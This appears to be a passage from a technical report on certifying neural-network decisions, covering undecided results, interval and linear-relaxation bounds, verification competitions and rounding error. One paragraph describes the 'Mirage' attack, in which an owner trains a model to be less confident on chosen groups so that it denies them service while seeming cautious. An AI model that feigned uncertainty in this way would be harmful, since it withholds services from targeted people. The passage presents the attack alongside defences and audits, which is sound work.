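An auditor must control the checking procedure, alone or jointly with others, so that the lender can't approve its own certificates. If the lender withholds a required field, or the auditor can't verify it, the result is undecided. Jülich also requires a way for affected people or auditors to challenge a certificate, and a log of any change that follows.

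Every undecided result must carry one of four reason classes:

- **U-EVIDENCE:** acceptable sources exist, but they do not yet justify either answer.
- **U-SCOPE:** the system can't confirm a condition such as the applicant's identity, the jurisdiction or the origin of a record.
- **U-MODEL:** the bounds on the score fit both outcomes.
- **U-COMPUTE:** a bound that settles the case may exist, but the system did not find one within its budget of time and computing power.

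### The case of the energy minister

Jülich illustrates the proposal with an invented scandal. A newspaper reports that an energy minister has leased national oil reserves to a few companies on very favourable terms, and rumours of gifts follow. Citizens ask an AI assistant whether the minister is corrupt. The assistant computes a score between 0 and 1 for how well the public record supports the accusation. The threshold for asserting the accusation is 0.7.

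At first the record contains only press reports, leaked documents and anonymous allegations, and the enclosure is [0.42, 0.81]. A conventional system might compute 0.73 and answer that corruption is likely. Jülich's assistant replies that it isn't entitled to assert or deny the accusation, and gives the interval as the reason. Then a congressional committee publishes a report based on subpoenaed documents and sworn testimony. The enclosure becomes [0.76, 0.84], and the assistant asserts the accusation. If the committee had cleared the minister, the enclosure might have been [0.12, 0.29], and the assistant would have denied the accusation.

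The second interval encloses the score for a larger public record. This is a different quantity from the one the first interval encloses, so the second interval doesn't tighten the first, and 0.84 can lie outside [0.42, 0.81]. The guarantee that settled results never reverse applies only while the record stays the same, so later evidence could still overturn the assertion.

The example has two problems. First, the assistant gives as its reason for abstaining that its interval includes the threshold. That reason belongs under U-MODEL and suggests that someone should improve the calculation, but a new document resolved the case. U-EVIDENCE would have directed citizens to what was missing. Second, an enclosure of [0.60, 0.68] would also lead to "Denied" under the same rule, although such a score shows only that support for the accusation falls short of 0.7 and hardly clears the minister. A lender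 has less difficulty, because its rule concerns the score itself.

Jülich presents these intervals as idealised evidential bounds, which he distinguishes from purely computational ones. A computational bound limits the error in calculating a fixed formula from fixed documents, and it could be very narrow even if every document were unreliable. The width of [0.42, 0.81] comes mostly from doubt about how much weight anonymous allegations deserve. Jülich says that capturing such doubt in practice would require formal methods for combining evidence, or conformal prediction. But a conformal interval can miss its target, so the proofs above would no longer guarantee the answer. The example illustrates how an interface could use evidential bounds without showing how to obtain sound ones.

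### What the lemma proves

Jülich supports the compulsory third status with a short lemma. It concerns a yes-or-no question, such as whether the score reaches 0.70, and a declared scope, such as all complete applications from one country. It has two premises:

1. The interface answers yes or no for every case in the scope.
2. Whenever it answers yes, it supplies a certificate that the checker accepts and that proves the answer.

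The question is therefore decidable throughout the scope, meaning that there is a procedure that always answers it correctly. The procedure in the proof runs the interface, checks the certificate and reports the answer.

As printed, the lemma's second premise is too weak. An interface that returned "no" for every application, without any valid certificate, would satisfy both premises and decide nothing. The proof also requires a sound certificate for every "no". Jülich clearly intends this, since he elsewhere describes the interface as sound for both answers, and the lemma is correct with this addition.

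The lemma also nearly restates its premises, because an interface that always gives a proved answer is already a decision procedure. Jülich calls it elementary and diagnostic. A designer can use it to see what must change when the system can't prove an answer for some case in the scope. The designer can allow undecided results, accept answers without proof, narrow the scope, or find a better method.

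The lemma does not show that any real model has cases that no method could decide. In the two-input network from the first section, the score reaches 0.70 when the logit reaches ln(7/3), about 0.847. For a debt of 0.6 and an income of 0.3, the logit is exactly 1, so a short calculation shows that the score is above 0.70. Comparisons can be undecidable for idealised real numbers that a program can access only through ever better approximations. If such a number lies exactly on the threshold, every interval may extend to both sides of it. For a deployed network, the usual causes of an undecided result are uncertain inputs, loose bounds and limited computing time. Jülich therefore makes every undecided result relative to a declared method and budget.

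### Undecided results and reject options

Many classifiers already have a reject option, a rule for giving no answer when confidence is low. The owner usually chooses the cut-off by balancing the number of cases answered against the share of wrong answers. For example, the lender might send every application scoring between 0.65 and 0.75 to a loan officer. It would refer an application scoring 0.73 even if the enclosure [0.729, 0.733] settled the case, and would answer automatically at 0.78 even if incomplete records meant the exact score could lie anywhere in [0.66, 0.86].

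The two rules give the same decisions if the lender can prove that the computed score is never wrong by more than 0.05. The enclosure of a score s is then [s − 0.05, s + 0.05], which leaves the case undecided when s is at least 0.65 and below 0.75. The owner of a reject option can choose the 0.05 freely, but a sound bound requires a proof of it.

Jülich therefore insists that the undecided status is not a tunable reject option, though he limits this claim to a fixed set of declared terms, including the scope, method and computing budget. Under those terms, the system must abstain whenever it lacks an adequate certificate. The lender can still change how often the system abstains by changing the terms. For instance, it could declare difficult applicants out of scope, which would move their cases from U-MODEL to U-SCOPE. The advantage over an ordinary reject option is that an auditor can see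 the change.

A reject option can also catch problems that an enclosure misses. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), legitimate reasons to abstain include inputs unlike the training data, rare inputs, and regions where even the best possible classifier would often be wrong. A model's enclosure could be extremely narrow for a type of business absent from its training data, so the lender may need a reject option as well as a bound.

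### The cost of abstaining

The most practical objection is that the system would abstain too often. Jülich accepts that intervals tend to widen as they pass through a deep network, and that strict interval bounds for large language models become too wide to settle any decision. He replies that frequent abstention often indicates weak evidence or loose bounds, and that unwarranted confidence does more harm in high-stakes domains. This is a good answer when the evidence is weak, but when only the bounds are loose, an applicant waits because of the lender's method, even though the point value may be accurate to several digits.

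Jülich also limits where the rule would apply, accepting that systems such as automatic brakes have little time for verification. He suggests certifying only a small final part of an otherwise conventional model. The bounds would then be narrower and need less computation, but they would take the output of the uncertified part as given. He concedes that people who receive too many undecided answers may turn to chatbots that always give a definite answer.

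Abstention also passes the decision to someone else. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), a model either predicts or passes the case to an outside decision-maker, often a person, and the training aims to improve their combined results. A lender should likewise judge its undecided cases by what happens to them afterwards. If loan officers refuse nearly all of them, an undecided result mostly just delays a refusal. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) adds that the timing of a handover can affect a patient's long-term outcome, and that a biased expert will make biased decisions. It still favours handing over when an automated decision could be harmful.

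Jülich expects groups that are under-represented or badly measured in the data to receive more undecided results, which could mean longer waits, closer scrutiny or exclusion. He proposes tracking how often each group receives undecided results and guaranteeing prompt escalation to a person. These measures would reveal unequal treatment, but they would shorten waits only if the institution employed enough people to handle the cases.

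Whoever sets the threshold has considerable power over the results. The enclosure [0.76, 0.84] supports an assertion if the threshold is 0.70, but leaves the decision open if it is 0.80. Jülich agrees that the threshold can't be derived mathematically and leaves the choice to legal, democratic or professional bodies. He argues that a published threshold is at least easier to challenge than one hidden in a model's training, though he doubts that deeply divided societies could easily agree on one.

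A system's owner could also use abstention to deny people a service while the system appears cautious. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes an attack called Mirage, in which the owner trains a model to be less confident about chosen groups of inputs while its predicted labels stay correct. The proposed defence uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove a statement about data without revealing the data.

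Sound bounds do not prevent this kind of abuse. A lender could compute narrow enclosures for the applicants it wanted and stop early for the others, and every enclosure would still be true. Jülich calls for outside auditors to examine the method and budget, and for controls on any later change to them. A rejected applicant with access to the model and the data could also compute a tighter sound enclosure, which would override the lender's wide one if it settled the case.

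## Passing intervals through a model

How wide an enclosure turns out to be depends heavily on the method that computes it. Suppose the lender uses a second, very small network to select applications for a fraud check. It takes two ratings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The lender flags an application if y reaches 1.6. One applicant's file contains neither rating, so the lender knows only that each lies in [0, 1].

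The exact range of y is [0, 1]. If both brackets are positive, y equals 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. If only one is positive, y equals that bracket, which is also at most 1. If neither is positive, y is 0. So no pair of ratings could get this applicant flagged. Checking every combination is easy with two units but infeasible with two thousand, so verifiers, the programs that compute bounds for neural networks, mostly use faster methods that give wider intervals.

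### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which applies interval arithmetic one layer at a time. The part of a layer before the ReLU is an affine function, Wx + b, where W is the matrix of weights and b holds the added constants. IBP describes each input interval by its centre c and its radius r, which is half the width, and computes

new centre = Wc + b, new radius = |W|r,

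where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. If input j can move by rⱼ, it can move output i by up to |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ in either direction, and in the worst case all these movements add up.

In the fraud network, both inputs have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The first bracket has centre 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the second has centre 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 and the same radius. Both brackets therefore lie in [−1, 1].

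ReLU is monotone, meaning that its output never falls when its input rises, so IBP only has to apply it to the two endpoints:

[ℓ, u] becomes [ReLU(ℓ), ReLU(u)].

This turns [−1, 1] into [0, 1] for each unit, so the sum of the two units lies in [0, 2]. Since 1.6 is inside that interval, the case is undecided. IBP needs two matrix multiplications per layer, while computing the score needs one, so IBP takes about twice as much computation.

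IBP can also carry out the difference test from the previous section, which compares two options by bounding the difference between their logits. If zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where h holds the outputs of the last hidden layer, then

zᵢ − zⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h + (bᵢ − bⱼ).

The verifier subtracts one logit's weights from the other's before applying intervals. If the fraud network's logits were h₁ + h₂ + 0.2 and h₁, where h₁ and h₂ are its two units, the difference would be h₂ + 0.2. This lies in [0.2, 1.2], so the first logit would always be larger.

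### The dependency problem

The bound of 2 for the fraud network is off by a factor of two because of the dependency problem mentioned earlier. Interval arithmetic does not track which quantities depend on the same input. The simplest example is x − x with x in [0, 1]. The answer is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1], as if the two occurrences of x could take different values.

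In the fraud network, the first unit reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, and the second reaches 1 only when x₂ is 1. IBP combines the two maxima anyway because it treats the units' intervals as independent. Each interval after the first layer is as narrow as possible on its own, but together they allow every pair of bracket values in the square where both run from −1 to 1. The pairs that can occur fill a diamond inside the square with half its area, and the corner that gives y = 2 lies outside the diamond.

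The losses multiply with depth. If every unit in a layer has 1,000 inputs with weights of 0.03 or −0.03, the absolute values of each unit's weights add up to 30, so the layer multiplies the radius by 30. Errors with random signs would mostly cancel, leaving the typical error about the same size. After five such layers, a relative rounding error of 6·10⁻⁸ on values near 1 grows to a radius of about 1.5, provided no ReLU cuts an interval short. Plain intervals can therefore become useless in a deep network even when the lender knows every input exactly.

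One remedy is to split the input range and bound each piece separately. If x₂ lies in [a, a + w], the first bracket is at most 1 − a and the second at most a + w, so y is at most 1 + w. With two halves, w is 0.5 and the bound is 1.5, which is enough to prove that the lender doesn't flag the application. Proving that y stays below 1.01 would take more than a hundred pieces.

Which input the verifier splits also matters. Splitting x₁ never helps here, because the piece that contains x₁ = 1 still gives a bound of 2. Splitting every input quickly produces too many pieces to check. A small colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs, and halving each would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

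### Affine arithmetic

Affine arithmetic addresses the dependency problem by tracking shared inputs. It writes each uncertain number as a centre plus multiples of symbols ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. A number x in [0, 1] becomes 0.5 + 0.5ε₁, so x − x is exactly 0 because the ε₁ terms cancel.

For the fraud network, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, so the two brackets are

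x₁ − x₂ = 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 = 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂.

These two expressions describe the diamond exactly. The diamond is a zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a sequence of affine forms that share their symbols. Affine layers lose no precision because they turn one zonotope into another, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

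A ReLU does lose something when its input can have either sign. Over [−1, 1], ReLU(z) lies between the parallel lines z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. Affine arithmetic therefore replaces it with the middle line plus a fresh symbol for the error, z/2 + 1/4 + ε/4. Adding the two units gives

y = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₃ + 0.25ε₄.

The symbol for x₂ no longer appears, and y lies in [−0.5, 1.5]. The upper limit is enough to decide the case without any splitting. The lower limit is looser than IBP's, which is 0. Both enclosures are sound, so the lender can intersect them to get [0, 1.5].

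Each such ReLU adds a symbol, and every later unit may need a term for it, so the expressions get long. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) mentions heuristics that limit the number of terms, which saves time but widens the bounds.

### Linear relaxation

A third method bounds each ReLU from above and below by two straight lines that don't have to be parallel. If the input z lies in [ℓ, u] with ℓ < 0 < u, the best upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

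ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

If ℓ is at least 0 or u is at most 0, ReLU is a straight line over the whole interval, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate it. Such a unit is called stable, and only unstable units widen the result.

In the fraud network both units are unstable with ℓ = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2, and

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 0.5 ≤ 1.5.

The x₂ terms cancel because the verifier waits until it has a formula in the original inputs before it inserts any numbers.

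CROWN, published in 2018, automates this for deep networks. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden units and works backwards. For an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It repeats this until only the inputs are left. The lines depend on the limits ℓ and u of every unit, so CROWN does a separate backward calculation for each layer, and the running time grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

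The lower line can be αz for any slope α from 0 to 1, and the choice affects the bound. In the fraud network, a slope of α for both units gives y ≥ α(2x₁ − 1) ≥ −α. A slope of 1 gives a lower bound of −1, and a slope of 0 gives the exact answer, 0. A successor, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. Every slope in the range gives a sound bound, so the program can stop adjusting at any time.

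### Branch and bound

No choice of lower slope improves the upper bound of 1.5. If the lender flagged applications at 1.2 instead of 1.6, linear relaxation would leave the case undecided, and the verifier would have to split it. Splitting works better with linear relaxation than with plain intervals. Halving the range of x₂ reduces the upper bound from 1.5 to 1.33. But splitting on whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative is often more efficient.

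With a threshold of 1.2, the steps are:

1. Suppose x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. The first unit outputs 0, so y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 ≤ 1, which settles this case.
2. Suppose x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. The first unit outputs x₁ − x₂, so y ≤ (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂)/2, which can still be 1.5. The verifier splits this case again.
3. If x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0 as well, then y = 2x₁ − 1 ≤ 1. If x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ 0, then y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1.

The largest of these bounds is 1, so the lender would not flag the application at 1.2 either. This procedure, called branch and bound, branches only where a bound is inconclusive, so it needed three final cases instead of four.

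β-CROWN adds the conditions created by splitting, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, to the linear bounds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN, which won, also uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. That method represents each unstable ReLU by a variable that is either 0 or 1 and passes the problem to a general optimization program.

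A method is complete if, given unlimited time, it always either proves a property or finds an input that violates it. An incomplete method may return "undecided" no matter how long it runs.

| Method | Upper bound on y | Main cost | Complete for ReLU networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2 | About two ordinary runs | No |
| IBP with x₂ in k equal pieces | 1 + 1/k | k times the cost of IBP; kᵈ times if all d inputs need splitting | Only in the limit |
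| Affine arithmetic | 1.5 | A term for every input and every unstable ReLU | No |
| Linear relaxation | 1.5 | Grows with the square of the number of layers | No |
| Branch and bound on ReLUs | 1 | Up to 2ⁿ cases for n unstable ReLUs | Yes |

Splitting the inputs can prove that y stays below 1.01 or 1.001 but never that y is at most 1, so it is complete only in the limit. Splitting on ReLUs ends after finitely many cases because the network is linear in each one. This doesn't work for functions such as softmax, because no finite number of splits makes them linear.

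### Why exact verification is hard

The 2ⁿ in the table is a worst case, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. Deciding whether some input in a given range makes a ReLU network violate a property is NP-complete. This means that a proposed violating input is quick to check, and that a fast general method for deciding whether one exists would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one in decades of trying.

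Checking is quick because someone who claims a violation exists can state which ReLUs are on and which are off. With these fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can efficiently find a violating input with that pattern or show that none exists.

To see why finding the answer is hard, consider 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". Let the inputs a, b and c stand for A, B and C, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

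ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such unit per clause, the output y₁ = 1 − (sum of the units) reaches 1 exactly when every clause is true.

The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and setting all of them to 0.5 would satisfy every clause. A second output, y₂, rules this out by summing ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula can therefore be satisfied exactly when some setting of the inputs gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so an algorithm that always settled the network question quickly could also be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

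The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark uses an encoding of this size, with one hidden unit per clause and two per variable. Ladner and colleagues trace its building blocks to the 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues that introduced the Reluplex verifier. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 instances, which had up to 100 variables each. NP-completeness therefore doesn't make every network hard to verify, but it does mean a lender can't count on an exact answer for a new network.

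A reported violation is also easier for an outsider to check than a report that none exists, because the outsider only has to run the network on the violating input. A proof that no violation exists may have to cover a huge number of cases. The competition doesn't yet require such proofs, though its organizers name this as a longer-term goal.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Since 2020, the annual competition has best shown what verifiers can do. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. A tool gets 10 points for proving the property or finding an input that violates it, gets nothing for an undecided result, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The time limits of all instances in a benchmark can add up to at most six hours.

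*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools. That year's competition had 16 benchmarks in its regular track and 9 in its extended track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won both years.

In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a violating input in 1,182. Almost a third of the instances came from safeNLP, a benchmark with tiny networks. Without safeNLP, the share of settled instances falls to 91%. The following selection shows how much the benchmarks differ. Network size is the number of parameters, meaning weights and added constants.

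| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
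| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The image benchmarks mostly test local robustness, which means whether the network keeps choosing the same label when every pixel may change by a small amount. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and its ten properties cover whole regions of flight situations. When researchers first verified these networks, single instances took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within the time limit. Another benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, tests whether a network's estimate of the remaining life of an aircraft part stays within bounds when some sensor readings shift by 5% to 40%. Seven tools settled all 62 of its instances.

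A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every instance for VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 62% for vision transformers (ViTs) about two thousand times smaller. Some of the VGGNet16 instances change a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's units stable. The ViT instances allow every pixel to change, and the proposers had removed those that a CROWN-like method could easily verify.

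Such choices make the overall success rate hard to apply to a new model. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, alone or with partners, and the participants voted on which benchmarks to include. Most teams could also tune their tools to the benchmarks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, suggests what a non-expert could achieve. It searches for a violation, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops. It settled 1,551 instances, fewer than half. Because it also ran without a graphics processor, its lack of branch and bound accounts for only part of the gap between it and the stronger tools.

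Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 instances. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organizers recorded no incorrect answers for Vibecheck and one for α,β-CROWN. Having no recorded errors is only moderate evidence that a tool is sound, because a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a violating input. Many verification algorithms also assume exact real arithmetic, so rounding can make their bounds false.

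### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, whose central component is the attention layer. For each word fragment, the layer computes a vector called a query and multiplies it by a vector called a key from each fragment it can draw on. Softmax turns the resulting scores into weights, which the layer uses to mix information from the fragments.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes how linear relaxation handles attention. The verifier encloses each matrix multiplication and the softmax between linear functions and carries these through the layers, as it does for ReLUs. The bounds are usually looser, however, because the query and the key are both uncertain, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies an uncertain number by a fixed weight. If the query and key both equal a number t in [−1, 1], their product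 t² lies in [0, 1], but interval multiplication gives [−1, 1].

Researchers disagree about the main obstacle to verifying transformers. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) calls them "stubbornly harder" to verify than simpler networks and attributes this to softmax. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, attributes it to the product of query and keys. He proves that this product makes it NP-hard to compute exact bounds for an attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention layer) when the inputs vary over a box.

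The mathematics supports Ataei on this point. Suppose the scores lie in known, independent intervals and the verifier must find the smallest value of a weighted average with softmax weights. Raising one score always moves the average toward that score's coefficient, so at the minimum every score can be at one of its endpoints. Scores with small coefficients take their upper limits and the rest take their lower limits. For K scores, the verifier can easily check the combinations, since there are at most K + 1 to try. Finding good intervals for the scores is harder, because of the products. *Vertex-Softmax* can still be right that existing tools lose a lot of precision at the softmax, since they usually replace it with looser linear bounds.

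Ataei's own method bounds a head with an error whose limit shrinks with the square of the size of the input change, so halving the change cuts that limit to a quarter. On GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, it gave tighter bounds than linear relaxation for every head. These bounds cover single heads and would still have to be passed through the rest of the model before anyone could use them to draw conclusions about its choice of words.

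Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, also worked on GPT-2, where they wanted to bound the difference between parts of the model and the simpler networks researchers use to interpret them. Because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", they treated each layer separately. They computed the values that reached a layer for various changed inputs, took the smallest convex region containing those values, and verified the layer on that region. The bound holds everywhere in the region, but a paraphrase they hadn't included could produce values outside it.

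The transformers in the competition are smaller still, with two or three layers and three attention heads per layer. They classify tiny images with about 60% accuracy. The proposers replaced layer normalization, a standard component, with a simpler one. ACT, another tool, reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. That result needs confirmation, because ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks and the proposers had removed most of the instances with known violations, the ones that would have exposed a faulty verifier.

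The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion, over two million times as many as the larger of the competition's transformers, and developers of current leading models rarely publish their sizes. Memory is one obstacle to computing bounds for models this large. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that standard versions of IBP and CROWN need all their matrices on a single processor, and adapts techniques from large-scale training to spread the matrices over several. Extra memory allows larger calculations but doesn't tighten loose bounds.

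For now, verifiers can handle a small network attached to a language model. In safeNLP, a language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the list, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. Each sentence has a box, the smallest one that contains the lists for its paraphrases, and the verifier must prove that the small network gives the right label everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found violations in the other 662. A violation may be a point that no real sentence produces, and the proofs don't cover the language model's conversion of sentences into numbers.

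### Training for tight bounds

A lender that can't get tight bounds for its model can train a different model. Two networks may compute exactly the same function and still have different interval bounds. For example, y never exceeds 1 in the fraud network, so the lender could replace it with

1 − ReLU(1 − y)

without changing a single score. Plain intervals put y in [0, 2], so 1 − y lies in [−1, 1], its ReLU in [0, 1], and the final result in [0, 1]. One extra unit makes IBP exact.

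According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, researchers have extended this idea to a general theorem that networks exist which approximate a given function and also allow tight interval bounds. But the known construction is likely to be exponentially large, so in practice developers look for suitable weights through training.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used IBP during training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training examples. Their method also reduces an upper bound on the worst error that any small change to an example could cause. IBP computes this bound from the weights with a simple formula, so training can adjust the weights to reduce it. They acknowledge that IBP's bounds can be quite weak for general networks, but with a suitable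 training schedule, the networks adapted until the bounds were tight. At the time, the method beat more sophisticated ones on three standard sets of images.

Training this way reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list results for six image classifiers trained with a recent descendant of this method. The four below were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The permitted change is how far each pixel's value may move on a scale of 255 steps. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no permitted change alters the label.

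| Network | Permitted change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2 steps | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CNN-7 | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8 steps | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Ordinary training can bring a network above 95% accuracy on the same photographs, but usually with a different design, so the exact loss of accuracy is hard to state. The table allows a cleaner comparison, since raising the permitted change from 2 steps to 8 lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points for the same CNN-7 design.

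The certified figures are lower limits because some images remain undecided. At 2 steps, the figure is 60.3% for the wide network and 66.0% for the narrow one. If every undecided image turned out to be robust, the figures would be 74.6% and 72.6%, and the order would reverse. The wide network may therefore be harder to verify rather than less robust. Even the newest tools leave difficult cases undecided. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 instances that the organizers drew from these classifiers and two others, with an average time limit of six minutes.

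Ladner and Althoff applied a related kind of training to one of the simpler networks that stand in for parts of GPT-2, and reduced their certified upper bound on its difference from the original by about 90%. They retrained only the stand-in, so GPT-2's weights didn't change. A lender that retrained its credit model, however, would be changing its decisions. It would have to show that the new model still predicts repayment well enough, and it couldn't use the new model's narrow enclosures to defend a refusal made by the old one.

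## Bounds derived by mathematical analysis

Interval arithmetic finds limits by running a calculation step by step on ranges. Mathematicians can sometimes prove a limit in advance instead, as a formula that covers a whole class of calculations. The lender then only has to put the case's numbers into the formula to get an analytic bound.

Mathematical analysis can give a tighter bound than interval arithmetic. Suppose the lender estimates an applicant's probability of default as x and uses x(1 − x) to measure how uncertain the outcome is. If x can be anything from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic gives [0, 1]·[0, 1] = [0, 1] because of the dependency problem. Rewriting x(1 − x) as 1/4 − (x − 1/2)² shows that it is never above 1/4. But someone has to find that algebra, whereas interval arithmetic works on almost any formula without it.

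### The rounding bound for a dot product

The best-known analytic bounds in computing concern rounding. A neural network spends most of its time on dot products, which are sums of the form x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ. Here the x's are a unit's inputs and the y's are its weights. Each multiplication and each addition rounds once, which multiplies its result by a factor 1 + ε, where |ε| is at most the unit roundoff u. For three products, the computed sum is

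((x₁y₁(1 + ε₁) + x₂y₂(1 + ε₂))(1 + ε₃) + x₃y₃(1 + ε₄))(1 + ε₅).

The first product carries three of these factors, one from its own multiplication and two from the additions that follow. In a sum of n products, none can carry more than n factors, because it goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions. Each product therefore enters the final sum multiplied by something between (1 − u)ⁿ and (1 + u)ⁿ. The lower limit is at least 1 − nu. For the upper limit, the binomial theorem gives

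(1 + u)ⁿ − 1 ≤ nu + (nu)² + (nu)³ + … = nu/(1 − nu),

where the series has a finite sum only if nu is below 1. Adding up the largest possible errors of all the products gives the bound:

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) · (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|).

Ipsen and Zhou (2019), in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, derive this traditional bound in much the same way. They also assume that no intermediate result is too large or too close to zero for the number format.

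For n = 4,096 in 32-bit arithmetic, nu is 2¹² · 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹², or about 0.000244. Suppose the last layer of a larger credit model adds up 4,096 products whose absolute values total 10, and the computed logit is 1.0. The exact sum is within 0.00245 of 1.0. A score of 0.70 corresponds to a logit of 0.847, so rounding in this sum can't have caused the refusal.

The bound holds for every order of addition, since no product goes through more than n − 1 additions in any order. Even if the lender and the reviewer use different machines, their results differ by at most twice the bound. A lender that knows the order can prove a smaller bound. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2024) notes that splitting the sum into two pieces almost halves the bound. If the hardware adds the products in pairs, then adds the pairs in pairs, and so on, each of the 4,096 products goes through only 12 additions, and the bound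 is about 13u, roughly 300 times smaller.

When large terms cancel, the bound can be much larger than the result. In the earlier sum of 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1, the absolute values of the terms total about 200 million, so the formula allows an error of up to 36. Both computed answers, 1 and 0, are within that distance of the exact answer, 1.

The formula also covers only one sum. If the inputs from the previous layer already have errors of up to e₁, …, eₙ, these can add |y₁|e₁ + … + |yₙ|eₙ to the total error. The radius grows the same way in IBP. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses rounding formulas to settle disputes over outsourced model runs. It describes carrying such bounds through a deep network as impractical and bounds each operator separately.

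### Rounding the bound itself

A computer also rounds when it evaluates the formula, so a carelessly computed bound can come out slightly too small. Outward rounding prevents this. The lender computes the dot product in ordinary arithmetic, with whatever fast software it normally uses, and then does the following:

1. It adds up the absolute products in upward mode.
2. It computes nu/(1 − nu) so that the result can only be too large, which means rounding 1 − nu down.
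3. It multiplies the two numbers in upward mode and calls the result B.
4. It subtracts B from the computed sum in downward mode and adds B to it in upward mode.

The two endpoints enclose the exact sum because the theorem bounds the errors of the ordinary run and outward rounding bounds the errors made in evaluating the formula. A reviewer can repeat the four steps on any machine that follows IEEE 754, without knowing the order in which the lender's hardware added the products.

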